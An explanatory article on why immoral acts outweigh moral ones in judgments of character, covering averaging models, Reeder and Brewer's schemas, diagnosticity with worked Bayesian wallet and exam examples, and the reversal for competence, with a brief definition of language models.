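# Why bad acts count for more than good ones in judgments of character, trust and intent, and whether language models share the asymmetry

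## What does it mean for bad information to outweigh good?

When people judge someone's character, they usually give a bad act more weight than a good one. Psychologists have measured this imbalance since the 1960s, first in ratings of how likeable a stranger sounds and later in judgments of trust. Philosophers have found a similar imbalance in judgments about whether someone caused a side effect on purpose.

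Suppose Dana spends a Saturday helping an elderly neighbor move house, and on Monday claims a taxi fare from her employer for a trip she never took. Suppose also that people who hear about only one of these acts find the help about as good as the false claim is bad. Most people who hear about both think somewhat badly of her. Few end up neutral, as they would if good and bad simply cancelled out. The puzzle is why the help doesn't make up for a lie of the same size.

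They have formed an impression, which is a perceiver's overall judgment of what another person is like. Impressions draw on traits, which are lasting dispositions, such as honesty or shyness, that people infer from behavior and use to predict future behavior. Each piece of information about a person has a valence, positive or negative, and an extremity, which is its distance from the neutral point of the scale. The negativity effect is the tendency for negative information to carry more weight in a judgment than equally extreme positive information. If Dana had emptied the company pension fund, the extremity of the act would be enough to explain a bad impression of her.

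### Measuring the weight

The classic experiments use short descriptions of imaginary people. In *Instructions for Impression Formation*, a typical version of the task, participants imagine a person whom two acquaintances have each described with one adjective, and rate how much they would like that person on a scale from 1 ("dislike very very much") to 9. Norman Anderson, the American psychologist whose work set the pattern for these studies, treated such a rating as a weighted average:

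R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

R is the impression. Each s is an item's scale value, meaning how good or bad it is, and each w is the item's weight, meaning how much it counts. The terms s₀ and w₀ are the scale value and weight of the initial impression, which Birnbaum (1974) describes as what the rater would think without any information. The larger w₀ is, the less any new fact changes the rater's impression.

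Suppose an initial impression starts at 0 (neutral) with a weight of 1, a kind act is worth +6, and a dishonest act is worth −6. The table shows the resulting impression if every act has a weight of 1, and if dishonest acts have a weight of 2 instead.

| What the rater learns | All acts weigh 1 | Dishonest acts weigh 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One kind act | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| One dishonest act | −3.0 | −4.0 |
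| Two kind acts | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Two dishonest acts | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| One of each | 0 | −1.5 |
| Two kind acts, one dishonest | +1.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, Dana's two acts cancel out. If the false claim counts double, she ends up at −1.5 and needs another kind act to return to neutral.

Researchers study combinations of acts because they can't tell an act's weight from a rating of that act alone, which mixes weight with value. If the false claim has a value of −4.5 and a weight of 2, it produces an impression of −3 on its own, as far from neutral as the +3 that the help produces alone. Together, the two acts produce an impression of −0.75.

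*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), a wide review of research on good and bad events, describes an early test that Anderson ran in 1965. He wanted to show that people judge someone by averaging everything they know about them, good and bad. He chose positive and negative traits that earlier ratings had placed equally far from neutral. But people described with only bad traits were rated farther from the midpoint than people described with only good ones, and people described with a mix were rated below the average of their traits. Hodges got a similar result in 1974 with pairs of traits. Averaging predicted the ratings only when both traits were good. Even when both were bad, the worse one counted for more.

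The same review describes Bolster and Springbett's 1961 study of job interviewers. An interviewer who leaned toward hiring needed an average of 3.8 unfavorable pieces of information to switch to rejection, while one who leaned toward rejection needed 8.8 favorable pieces to switch to hiring. Some of the imbalance may be prudence specific to hiring, though, since a bad employee may cost a firm more than a missed good one.

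Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, report that direct tests count against the possibility that raters average evenly and only use the numbers on the scale unevenly, making the bad end look more crowded than it is. They also report that a person with one good and one bad trait is usually rated dislikeable, and only slightly more likeable than a person with two bad traits. This result is more lopsided than the table above, and a weight of 2 for the bad trait would be too small to produce it.

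A fixed weight of any size may be too simple. In *Morality Judgments* (1972), Birnbaum had people rate pairs of objectionable acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. The ratings depended on how far apart the two acts were as well as on their average, which no model with constant weights allows. Fixed weights also imply that enough good deeds will always outweigh the bad ones, because each new good deed pulls the average closer to +6. But Riskey and Birnbaum concluded from a 1974 study of moral judgments that once a person has done evil, perhaps no number of good deeds is enough to produce a favorable impression. The averaging formula is therefore better read as a way to measure the imbalance in a given set of items than as a general law of how people judge a person's life.

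It also leaves open where the unequal weights come from. Mellers and colleagues assume that an adjective brings to mind a spread of people, some more likeable than others. Intelligent people are often likeable, but some clearly are not, so "intelligent" leaves a rater less certain than "cruel" does. On their account, a rater who hears a good and a bad adjective settles on the point where the risk of being too generous, given the bad adjective, equals the risk of being too harsh, given the good one. When the spreads are symmetric, the result is an average in which each adjective is weighted by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its spread. A bad adjective with half the spread of a good one therefore counts twice as much. To test their assumption, they had participants imagine 100 people who fit an adjective and say how many they would dislike very much, dislike, feel neutral toward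 and so on. The spreads for unfavorable adjectives were indeed narrower. The idea resembles cue diagnosticity, which is how well a behavior separates people who have a trait from people who lack it, though Mellers and colleagues apply it to liking.

### The wider claim that bad is stronger than good

The negativity effect concerns how people weigh facts about a person. Baumeister and colleagues defend a much broader claim, that bad is stronger than good. They use "good" for desirable, beneficial or pleasant outcomes and "bad" for the opposite. "Stronger" means that bad things have larger, more consistent or more lasting effects than good things of the same kind. For example, losing $50 upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them, and a bad day lowers well-being on the next day, whereas a good day has no effect on the next. They allow that many good events can outweigh one bad one. Their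 explanation is evolutionary. An animal that overlooks an opportunity may only regret it, but one that overlooks a danger even once may die.

Some evidence that bad information outweighs good comes from studies that don't involve judging character. In *Negative Information Weighs More Heavily on the Brain*, Ito, Larsen and colleagues (1998) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while students looked at pictures. The first experiment used two pleasant pictures, a red Ferrari and people on a roller coaster, and two unpleasant ones, a mutilated face and a handgun aimed at the camera. The team had matched the two kinds for extremity, arousal and how often they appeared, but the unpleasant pictures still produced a larger brain response at the stage where the viewer sorts a picture as good or bad. This is limited evidence, because the experiment had only 25 usable participants and four pictures,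 and nobody in it was judging a person. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole asymmetry to how people fill in rating scales.

The review by Baumeister and colleagues was broad but not systematic. They could not search the literature systematically for words as common as "good" and "bad", so they started from roughly 100 replies to an email request sent to social psychologists. They also gave more weight to agreement across many fields than to the strength of the evidence in each one. Although they looked for exceptions, a search of that kind probably finds striking confirmations more readily than null results. Sperlich and Unkelbach report one exception in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*. They reanalyzed data from many experiments in which people come to like or dislike a neutral thing because it appears alongside something pleasant or unpleasant,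 and found no negativity bias.

Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, also defend the general claim but concede a good deal. For instance, they think the evidence favors a positive bias in memory, because people gradually neutralize bad memories. They also divide the claim into four parts, which is useful because a study may support one part without bearing on the others.

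Negative potency means that a bad event feels stronger than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Showing this requires a common measure such as money, but Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that plain wins and losses of money do not show it reliably in their unpublished data. More reliable evidence comes from the endowment effect, in which people ask around twice as much to give up an object they have just received as others will pay to get it.

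There is less evidence for steeper negative gradients, the idea that as an event comes closer in space or time, a bad one gets worse faster than a good one gets better. The clearest demonstration is a 1948 experiment in which Brown measured how hard rats pulled toward food or away from a shock at different points in an alley. The pull away from the shock changed more sharply with distance than the pull toward food.

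Rozin and Royzman consider negativity dominance the most robust part. It means that people judge a combination of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, even when each part is counted at the value they feel it has. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. If the two together still feel bad, potency cannot be the reason, because the amounts were chosen to offset it. The last part, negative differentiation, is that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones, and have a richer vocabulary for the bad ones.

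Dana's case is an example of dominance, because the two acts felt equally strong when people heard about them separately. Rozin and Royzman also classify impressions of people in general as dominance. They rely on a 2000 study by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis, which found no negativity bias when comparing people described only by good attributes with people described only by bad ones. That fits poorly with Anderson's result, in which wholly bad descriptions were rated farther from neutral than wholly good ones. The evidence that bad outweighs good in an impression is stronger for people who have done both good and bad things.

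### Attention as well as weight

If perceivers give bad behavior extra weight, they may also look at it for longer. The social psychologist Susan Fiske tested this in *Attention and weight in person perception* (1980) with 126 undergraduates. Some took part in a preliminary study that established how good or bad each behavior looked. The rest viewed slides of 16 people, with two photographs of each person. One photograph showed how sociable the person's behavior was, and the other showed their level of civic activism. Participants changed the slides themselves, so the time they spent on each one measured their attention. They then rated how likeable each person was, and Fiske used Anderson's model to work out how much each behavior had counted.

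In Fiske's study, people gave more weight to negative behaviors and looked at them longer, and they did the same for extreme behaviors, whether good or bad. A quirk in how people use rating scales could not have produced the difference in looking times, but that difference does not show that looking longer makes a behavior count for more. Fiske thought that both weight and looking time depend on how informative a behavior is, which would also explain why very good acts received some of the same extra weight and attention as bad ones.

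Fiske asked only about likeability, and neither kind of behavior involved honesty. Much of the later research focuses on whether a behavior concerns a person's morality, competence or sociability. Morality covers honesty and fairness, competence (which some researchers call ability) covers skill and intelligence, and sociability covers friendliness. Dana's false claim counts against her morality but reveals almost nothing about whether she is good at her job or friendly.

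Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give bad conduct more weight than good. A language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a given text, and it produces text by selecting one and repeating the step. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to better predict an enormous body of text, much of it written by people and full of their judgments of one another. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers.

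## Why does one immoral act reveal more than one moral act?

Honest and dishonest people both pay for most of their groceries, so seeing a stranger pay tells us little about the stranger's honesty. Seeing the stranger slip a steak under a coat tells us a good deal, because few honest people would do that. According to a leading explanation of the negativity effect in moral judgment, bad acts count for more because people believe that almost anyone might do a good deed but only some would do a seriously bad one.

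### Reeder and Brewer's three schemas

The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer developed the idea in 1979. Attribution researchers, who study how people explain behavior, usually ask how an observer infers a trait from an act. Reeder and Brewer started instead with what an observer expects from someone who has the trait. They argued that observers assume each level of a trait goes with a certain range of behavior, and that these assumptions take three forms, or schemas.

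Under a partially restrictive schema, people mostly behave in line with their trait but can depart from it somewhat in either direction. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017), an experimental paper that builds on the model, gives kindness as an example. A kind person may snap at a colleague after a bad night, and an unkind one may be charming at a party. An observer who sees one unkind act will therefore wonder whether the person was in a bad mood or was provoked, and may need to see many such acts before deciding that the person is unkind. Kind acts call for the same caution, so good and bad acts count about equally.

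In a fully restrictive schema, each level of the trait goes with only one level of behavior. An observer who thought about punctuality this way would expect punctual people never to be late and unpunctual people never to be on time. The observer could then tell which kind of person someone was from a single arrival, whether late or on time, so good and bad acts would again count equally.

Only the hierarchically restrictive schema produces an imbalance, because observers who use it expect a far narrower range of behavior from people at one end of a trait than from people at the other. Reeder and Brewer applied it to morality, with the narrower range for moral people. The table shows what an observer with this schema expects, as described in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017).

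| Person | Acts the observer expects | Acts the observer finds unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Very honest | Very honest ones | Very dishonest ones |
| In between | In-between and very honest ones | Very dishonest ones |
| Very dishonest | Anything from very dishonest to very honest | None |

An observer can use these expectations to infer a person's character from an act. A very honest act could come from someone in any of the three rows, so it rules nobody out. Only the last row includes very dishonest acts, so seeing one points to a very dishonest person.

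Honest people have the narrower range of behavior partly because they seldom gain anything by seeming dishonest, while dishonest people have many reasons to behave honestly. They want to stay out of trouble and be liked, and a swindler has to repay small loans to get a large one.

The meaning of the word "honest" may also play a part. Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, which allow no exceptions, from imperfect duties, which people may sometimes set aside. Telling the truth is a perfect duty, and giving to charity is an imperfect one. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* describes a 1999 study in which Trafimow and Trafimow found that people make a similar distinction without philosophical training. Participants lost their good opinion of someone faster after a breach of a perfect duty than after a breach of an imperfect one. On this reading, "honest" is a little like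 "vegetarian", because eating one steak puts that label in doubt, while ordering one salad doesn't make people doubt that someone eats meat.

This suggests why Dana's false taxi claim reveals more about her than her help with the move, though the two acts can look equally extreme. Observers treat the false claim as strong evidence that she is dishonest, but her help as weak evidence even that she is kind.

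The line between the schemas may be less clear than Kant's distinction implies. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer, in *Keeping up impressions*, also hold that people infer different traits by different rules. But in their example, a man who is somewhat argumentative at a second meeting may lose his reputation for being nice sooner than a woman who is a bit reserved loses hers for being outgoing. If they are right, a reputation for niceness is more fragile than a partially restrictive schema allows.

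Reeder and colleagues later tested these expectations directly, in experiments that Rusconi and colleagues summarize. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly for one. The results were more mixed when participants judged how often people generally behave in certain ways. They expected people of middling morality to do very moral things more often than very immoral ones, which fits the table, but they showed no clear imbalance when judging how often people at the two extremes do middling things. The mixed results matter because an observer who has just seen an act needs to know how likely each kind of person was to do it, and what a person would attempt for a reward is only part of that.

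### Behavior as a diagnostic cue

The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed the idea into a more general theory in papers published in 1987 and 1989, treating impression formation as a kind of categorization. The Korean paper *부정성 편파와 긍정성 편파가 집단에 대한 인상형성에 미치는 영향* (2008), a study of how people form impressions of groups, describes the steps in this process. An observer uses a person's behavior as a set of cues to try to place them in a trait category, such as "honest" or "dishonest". A cue is diagnostic to the extent that it makes one category seem more likely and the others less likely. If cues conflict, the more diagnostic ones decide the category. Skowronski and Carlston thought memory contributes to this effect, because a diagnostic cue is more closely linked to the trait and to remembered examples of typical behavior, and so brings the category to mind more forcefully.

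The same paper compares robbing a bank with wrestling a robber to the ground. Observers assume that mainly bad people rob banks, but they think a bad person might also stop a robber. So they infer bad character from the robbery but don't infer good character from the act of courage, even though both acts are extreme.

The theory goes beyond the schemas by treating diagnosticity as a matter of degree, so a very good act can count for more than a mildly good one, as it did for Fiske's participants. It also predicts that good acts will count for more than bad ones in areas where they distinguish people better, as Skowronski and Carlston argued they do for competence. Explanations based on the rarity or clarity of negative information do not readily predict this reversal.

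To measure diagnosticity, Skowronski and Carlston asked participants how likely people with a given trait were to behave in ways that did or didn't fit it. The traits were "honest", "dishonest", "intelligent" and "stupid", and the behaviors included moderate and extreme ones. The estimates for morality followed Reeder and Brewer's pattern. Participants thought a dishonest person was more likely to act honestly than an honest person was to act dishonestly. But Rusconi and colleagues point out that Skowronski and Carlston pooled moderate and extreme behaviors when they reported this result. It therefore can't show that the pattern holds for both, and later work on moderate behaviors gives reason to doubt that it does.

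Estimates of this kind can go straight into a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an act if the person has a trait, divided by its probability if the person lacks it. For honesty, with "dishonest" standing for anyone who lacks the trait, the ratio is

LR = P(act | honest) / P(act | dishonest)

P(act | honest) means the probability that an honest person would do it. A ratio above 1 favors honesty and a ratio below 1 favors dishonesty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives

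odds of honesty after the act = odds of honesty before the act × LR

If an observer starts from even odds, the probability that the person is honest becomes LR / (1 + LR). This formula makes precise what Skowronski and Carlston meant by a cue that raises the probability of one category and lowers that of another. It assumes only that observers respond roughly as if they had done the arithmetic.

An unusual act does not necessarily reveal character. Suppose that 1% of honest people and 1% of dishonest people would send a lost wallet back by taxi. The ratio is 1, so an observer who sees someone do this learns nothing about that person's honesty.

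### One wallet kept, five returned

Suppose an observer believes that an honest person would return a lost wallet with probability 0.95 and a dishonest person with probability 0.60. These invented numbers follow the hierarchically restrictive schema, in which honest people nearly always act honestly and dishonest people often do too. The observer initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

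| What the stranger does | Probability if honest | Probability if dishonest | Likelihood ratio | Observer's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the wallet | 0.95 | 0.60 | About 1.6 in favor of honesty | 61% honest |
| Keeps the wallet | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 in favor of dishonesty | 89% dishonest |

Returning the wallet raises the observer's belief in the stranger's honesty by 11 percentage points, from 50% to 61%. Keeping it lowers that belief by 39 points, to 11%. If the stranger keeps one wallet and then returns others, the belief rises to 17% after one return, 24% after two, 33% after three and 44% after four. It passes 50% only after the fifth return, when it reaches 55%. Enough good deeds can therefore outweigh a bad one, as Baumeister and colleagues maintain for good and bad events in general, but in this case it takes five.

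This asymmetry does not involve prejudice against the stranger. Beforehand, the observer expects a return with probability 0.775, the average of 0.95 and 0.60, and a theft with probability 0.225. Weighted by these probabilities, the 11-point rise after a return and the 39-point fall after a theft cancel out exactly. The theft has the larger effect because the observer expected it less. An observer with these beliefs would be wrong to give both acts the same weight.

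The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An observer who is 90% sure that a friend is honest drops to 53% if the friend keeps a wallet, and rises only to 93% if the friend returns it. Keeping the wallet has a likelihood ratio of 8 for both the friend and the stranger, but it leaves the observer undecided about the friend and fairly sure that the stranger is dishonest.

Rusconi and colleagues review two older findings that fit the example. Rothbart and Park found that people think it takes many instances to confirm that someone is honest but few to disconfirm it. In an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider, most participants described a person as dishonest after a single dishonest act.

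### Tests of the model

Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 work also included an experiment in which each participant rated their impressions of 25 people. Each person was described by two acts, and each act came from one of five levels, from extremely immoral to extremely moral. Ratings depended heavily on the second act when the first was extremely moral, but when the first was extremely immoral, the person got a poor rating and the second act made little difference.

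The wallet numbers follow the same pattern. After one return, a second return raises belief in honesty to 71% and a theft lowers it to 17%, a gap of more than 50 points. After one theft, a return raises it to 17% and a second theft lowers it to 2%, a gap of 15 points. The second act makes less difference after a theft because the observer has already learned most of what they wanted to know.

In 1986, Reeder and Coovert studied how people revise an impression of someone's morality. In studies of this kind, participants form a view of a person and then learn something new. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) cite the 1986 study among the evidence that negative information changes an existing impression more than positive information does. The same happens in the wallet example, where a theft after a return lowers belief in honesty from 61% to 17%, while a return after a theft raises it only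 from 11% to 17%.

The final belief is 17% in both orders. The immoral act carries more information whether it comes first or second, so a bad first impression may seem to stick when a good one doesn't, even though the example has no special rule for first impressions. If there were an order effect, the final judgments of two people who did the same things in a different order would differ.

These results support the claim that immoral acts carry extra weight, but they are weaker evidence about why. The weighted average introduced earlier also predicts these results if dishonest acts count double, but it doesn't explain why they would. Skowronski and Carlston derive the weight from separate measurements of how likely people think each kind of person is to do each kind of thing. The agreement between those estimates and the impressions is stronger evidence for their theory than these results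 are, and so is the theory's success in predicting when good acts will count for more.

The 2008 Korean study extended the test from individuals to groups. Half of its 80 students read about moral and immoral acts, which other students had already rated on a 9-point scale. Members of one group had done extremely good things (average rating 7.73), such as raising an orphan as their own child, or extremely bad things (2.27), such as killing an elderly person and hiding the body. Members of the other group had done mildly good things (6.46) or mildly bad things (3.53). Each group contained as many good acts as bad ones, so if good and bad acts cancelled out, students should have rated both groups close to the midpoint of 5.

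When the students read about 16 members of each group, they rated the group with extreme members 3.45 overall and the mild group 4.75, so the murders and burglaries outweighed the adoptions. When they read about only four members of each, they rated both groups 4.00. The paper's explanation is that people expect members of a group to differ, so they need more evidence before forming a firm view of the group. That fits the idea of diagnosticity, since a burglary reveals much more about the burglar than about the burglar's neighbors. But only about 20 students took part in each condition, and when they rated the groups specifically on morality, the amount of information made no reliable difference.

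A match between perceived diagnosticity and weight also doesn't prove that one causes the other. In Northern Illinois University's *Research Interests*, Skowronski argues that perceptions of diagnosticity cause these biases, but acknowledges that many colleagues favor motivational or emotional causes. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* supports a role for emotion, citing five studies from 2005 in which Trafimow and colleagues found that feelings help to cause judgments of moral traits. The two explanations are compatible, though. The paper proposes that a strong bad feeling may be how people with no interest in Kant's philosophy quickly recognize a revealing act. In its own experiment, participants responded faster to acts that the schemas class as diagnostic than to other acts.

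### The model's assumptions

Counting five returns as five separate pieces of evidence assumes that, if the observer already knew whether the stranger was honest, seeing one return would not change the probability of the next. This assumption is often false. Suppose the stranger found all five wallets in an office with a security camera, and anyone who returned one there would have returned them all. The five returns would then support honesty no more than one does, and belief in the stranger's honesty after an earlier theft would stay at 17% instead of rising to 55%. The same problem arises when a swindler behaves well for months to win someone's confidence. Bad acts can also share a cause, so three false expense claims filed on one stressful afternoon are weaker evidence of dishonesty than three filed in different years.

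The wallet example also assumes that people are either honest or dishonest and never change. Reeder and Brewer allowed for levels in between, and a fuller calculation would spread the observer's belief over those levels. It would also account for the possibility of reform, which makes an old theft less revealing about what someone is like today and means recent returns deserve more weight than the formula gives them. A dishonest person is more likely to return a wallet when a police officer is nearby than on an empty street, so the ratio depends on the setting as well as the act.

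Finally, the model uses the probabilities the observer believes, which may be wrong. An observer who thinks that 5% of honest people would keep a wallet ends up 89% sure that someone who keeps one is dishonest. If the true figure is 15%, the ratio is only 2.7, and the observer should be only 73% sure. The observer reasons correctly, but from too high an opinion of honest people. The model can therefore explain why someone gives a bad act more weight without showing that the weight is justified.

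The conclusion is especially sensitive to the smallest of the four numbers, the chance that an honest person would do the bad thing. If the observer lowers it from 5% to 1%, the ratio for keeping the wallet rises from 8 to 40, and the stranger needs eight returns instead of five to make up for one theft. The ratio for returning it hardly changes, from 1.58 to 1.65. If the observer believes that no honest person would ever do the bad thing, no number of returns is enough. That may be why Riskey and Birnbaum found that good deeds might never redeem a person who had done evil. Few people are that certain about pocketing a wallet, but many would say that a decent person would never poison a neighbor's dog.

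## Why does the pattern reverse for competence?

Suppose Dana once traced an accounting error that everyone else in her department had missed, and a month later failed to find a similar one. Colleagues who know about both will probably still think she is unusually good with figures. Her success counts for more than her failure, whereas her false taxi claim counted for more than her help with the move. Psychologists call it a positivity effect when positive information carries more weight than equally extreme negative information.

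The explanation again uses Reeder and Brewer's hierarchically restrictive schema, but here people low in the trait have the narrow range of behavior. Able people sometimes do badly because they are tired, bored or not trying. People without the ability do badly nearly every time, however much they want to succeed. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* gives the example of slam-dunking a basketball. A player who manages it must have the ability, but a miss is hard to interpret because even Michael Jordan missed occasionally.

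Honest people and unskilled people both behave within a narrow range, but only honest people do so by choice. An honest cashier could empty the till but chooses not to, while a beginner at the piano can't play a difficult sonata even if he wants to. A dishonest person can therefore pass as honest for months, while the beginner can't pass as a concert pianist for even a minute. Able people can fake incompetence, though, as a pool hustler does by losing the first few games to raise the stakes.

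### One hard problem, solved or failed

Suppose 40% of able people and 5% of unable people would solve a mathematics problem in the time allowed. An observer initially thinks a student is equally likely to be able or unable. The likelihood ratio works as it did in the wallet example.

| What the student does | Probability if able | Probability if unable | Likelihood ratio | Observer's new belief |
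|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 in favor of ability | 89% able |
| Fails to solve it | 0.60 | 0.95 | About 1.6 against ability | 39% able |

These numbers are the reverse of those in the wallet example. Solving the problem raises the observer's belief in the student's ability by 39 percentage points, and failing lowers it by 11. If the student solves one problem and then fails others of the same difficulty, the belief falls from 89% to 83%, 76%, 67% and 56% over the first four failures. It drops below 50% only after the fifth, and even that assumes the failures are separate pieces of evidence, when a single cause, such as a week of flu, could explain all five.

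Whether success or failure counts for more depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that 99% of able people and 70% of unable people would solve an easier problem. Solving it raises an observer's belief that someone is able from 50% to only 59%, but failing lowers it to 3%. Similarly, people would worry about an accountant who added two and two incorrectly, but wouldn't admire one for getting it right. The positivity effect should therefore appear for demanding tasks, and a negativity effect for very easy ones.

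A success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability only because unable people almost never succeed, so the extra weight of a success should also shrink when people can succeed by luck. If the problem comes with four possible answers, and everyone who can't solve it picks one at random, 55% of able people and 29% of unable people will get it right. The ratio for a correct answer drops from 8 to 1.9, while the ratio for a wrong one stays at about 1.6.

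### Experiments on competence

In Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 work, participants thought an intelligent person was more likely to act stupidly than a stupid person was to act intelligently. Consistent with this belief, they gave intelligent acts more weight than stupid ones when forming impressions.

This effect differed in size from the negativity effect for morality. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* notes that Skowronski and Carlston's participants gave immoral acts negative ratings that were more extreme than the positive ratings they gave displays of ability, and that their ratings covered a wider range for morality than for ability. The paper's own experiment, in which participants read 32 short scenarios, also produced more extreme ratings for morality than for ability.

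Later evidence for the reversal is mixed. Rusconi and colleagues examined moderate traits and behaviors in four studies with Italian and American participants. Overall, people expected a competent person to act incompetently more readily than they expected an incompetent person to act competently. This confirms the expectations behind the positivity effect, but doesn't show that a competent act carries more weight than an incompetent one in an impression.

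*The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* examines the traits people infer from a description of behavior without being asked. Its results, from Chinese undergraduates, suggest a negativity bias for warmth, which covers both morality and sociability, but not for competence. The lack of a negativity bias for competence is weaker evidence of a reversal than a positivity bias would be, but it still counts against the idea that bad information always dominates.

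*Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) reports the clearest failure to find the positivity effect. In its second experiment, 96 students at Lund University in Sweden read about eight people, half mainly competent and half mainly incompetent. They read ten behaviors per person, one at a time and with the people interleaved, and after each behavior rated how competent that person seemed on a slider from 0 to 100. By the end, ratings of the competent people had risen by 18.3 points on average and ratings of the incompetent people had fallen by 19.8. The difference in size between these shifts was well within what chance would produce. A third experiment, which combined competence with warmth, did not find the positivity effect either.

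The behaviors may explain much of why the slider ratings showed no positivity effect. One person memorized the groceries and didn't need a shopping list, and another forgot to bring warm clothes on a winter holiday. Plenty of people with no special ability can remember a shopping list, so doing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even so, the expectations that Rusconi and colleagues found for moderate behaviors imply at least a small positivity effect.

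The students also estimated how likely each person was to do various things in the future. They thought the competent people were 14 percentage points more likely to act competently than incompetently, and the incompetent people 9 points more likely to act incompetently than competently. A general tendency to expect a little more competence than incompetence from everybody accounts for the whole 5-point gap, so the gap isn't evidence of a positivity effect.

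The evidence is more limited for competence than for morality. Silver et al. note that researchers have paid less attention to how people update their impressions of competence and how long those updates last.

### Rarity as a single explanation

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, proposed that bad acts count for more in judgments of morality, and good performances in judgments of competence, because people give more weight to behavior they think is rare. Most people behave decently most of the time and perform unremarkably, so immoral acts and brilliant performances stand out.

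Participants read a series of behaviors by one person that changed from good to bad or from bad to good. In one of the moral sequences, quoted by Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias”*, Laura translates items for a foreigner in a restaurant, gives money to charity, and then heckles a woman speaking on human rights. Other sequences concerned ability.

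The experiment found that participants saw immoral behaviors as less common than moral ones, and competent behaviors as less common than incompetent ones. In both cases, the less common kind changed their impressions more, so there was a negativity effect for morality and a positivity effect for competence.

The team also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They focused on regions that were more active when participants changed their minds because of an immoral act or a highly competent one. The clearest result came from the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area low on the outer side of the frontal lobe. It responded more to these revealing behaviors than to others, and its activity also varied with how common participants thought a behavior was.

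Three regions on the left side of the brain showed similar patterns: the matching part of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior frontal gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus. In further analyses, however, these regions responded mainly to immoral acts. The right-side result fits a single principle for both domains, but the left-side results suggest that the brain does some additional processing of immoral acts.

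These scans can't show what the regions were computing. A rare act is also surprising, so a region that reacts to surprise would be more active whether or not the impression changed. In a later fMRI study, *Neural dissociations between meaningful and mere inconsistency in impression updating*, Mende-Siedlecki and Todorov asked whether such activity reflects a change in the stored impression or only a response to the inconsistency, and wrote that each region's contribution remained unclear. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the rarity account than the scans are.

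### Rarity and diagnosticity

Rarity and cue diagnosticity often go together, and there is a mathematical reason for it. When only two outcomes are possible, the expected rise and fall in belief cancel out, as they did for the wallet. So if the outcomes reveal anything at all,

shift after the rarer outcome / shift after the commoner outcome = P(commoner outcome) / P(rarer outcome)

In the hard-problem example, the observer expects a solution with probability 0.225 and a failure with probability 0.775. Failure is 3.4 times as likely, and a solution shifts the observer's belief more than a failure does by the same ratio (39 points against 11). Knowing that solutions are rarer than failures is therefore enough to know that a solution will change the belief more.

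But the rarity of a success or failure doesn't determine how much it reveals about a person. A lottery jackpot is a very rare success, but, like the wallet sent back by taxi, it reveals nothing, because clever and foolish buyers have the same chance with each ticket.

A common act can also be very revealing. Suppose half the people in a room speak Finnish, and a visitor asks each person a question in Finnish. If 95% of the speakers and 5% of the others answer sensibly, half the room will answer sensibly, but a sensible answer will still have a likelihood ratio of 19, more than twice the ratio for solving the hard problem.

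How rare a behavior is depends on the mix of people in a group as well as on how often able and unable people do it. If 90% of the students in a class are able, 36.5% of the class will solve the hard problem, but if only 10% are able, 8.5% will. In both classes, able students are eight times as likely as the others to solve it. Someone who judged by rarity alone would wrongly treat a solution as stronger evidence of ability in the weaker class. An experiment that varied the mix of people could separate the two explanations. The 2013 results can't, because the immoral and competent behaviors in that study were rare as well as diagnostic.

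Uhlmann and Zhu argue that highly unusual behavior is informative when nothing outside the person explains it. Theft often has a plausible outside cause, such as poverty. Observers have much more trouble thinking of one for a man who has sex with a chicken carcass, an example from research on moral intuition, so they attribute the act to something about him. If someone had forced him to do it at gunpoint, the act would be even rarer but would reveal far less about him.

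Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues refer to "frequency-derived" diagnosticity, which suggests a more modest version of their claim, that people may use rarity as a shortcut for judging how revealing an act is. How often an act occurs is easier to estimate than how often two different kinds of people would do it, and the rarer of two opposite acts is usually the more revealing. The shortcut fails for lottery wins, which are rare but reveal little about the winner.

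### What the reversal rules out

If people had a uniform bias toward the negative, failures would outweigh successes just as dishonest acts outweigh honest ones, whether the bias came from an evolved alertness to danger or from a habit of using rating scales unevenly. But in judgments of competence, successes outweigh failures. This reversal, called the positivity effect, is the strongest evidence against a uniform bias. Many other findings show only that the negativity effect grows or shrinks, which is usually compatible with a uniform bias.

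The reversal is compatible with a general negativity bias that operates alongside diagnosticity but has a smaller effect. In judgments of morality, both would give more weight to bad behavior, producing a large negativity effect. In judgments of competence, they would oppose each other, leaving a small positivity effect, or none when the behaviors reveal little. Experiments, including the one in Lund, have found roughly this pattern.

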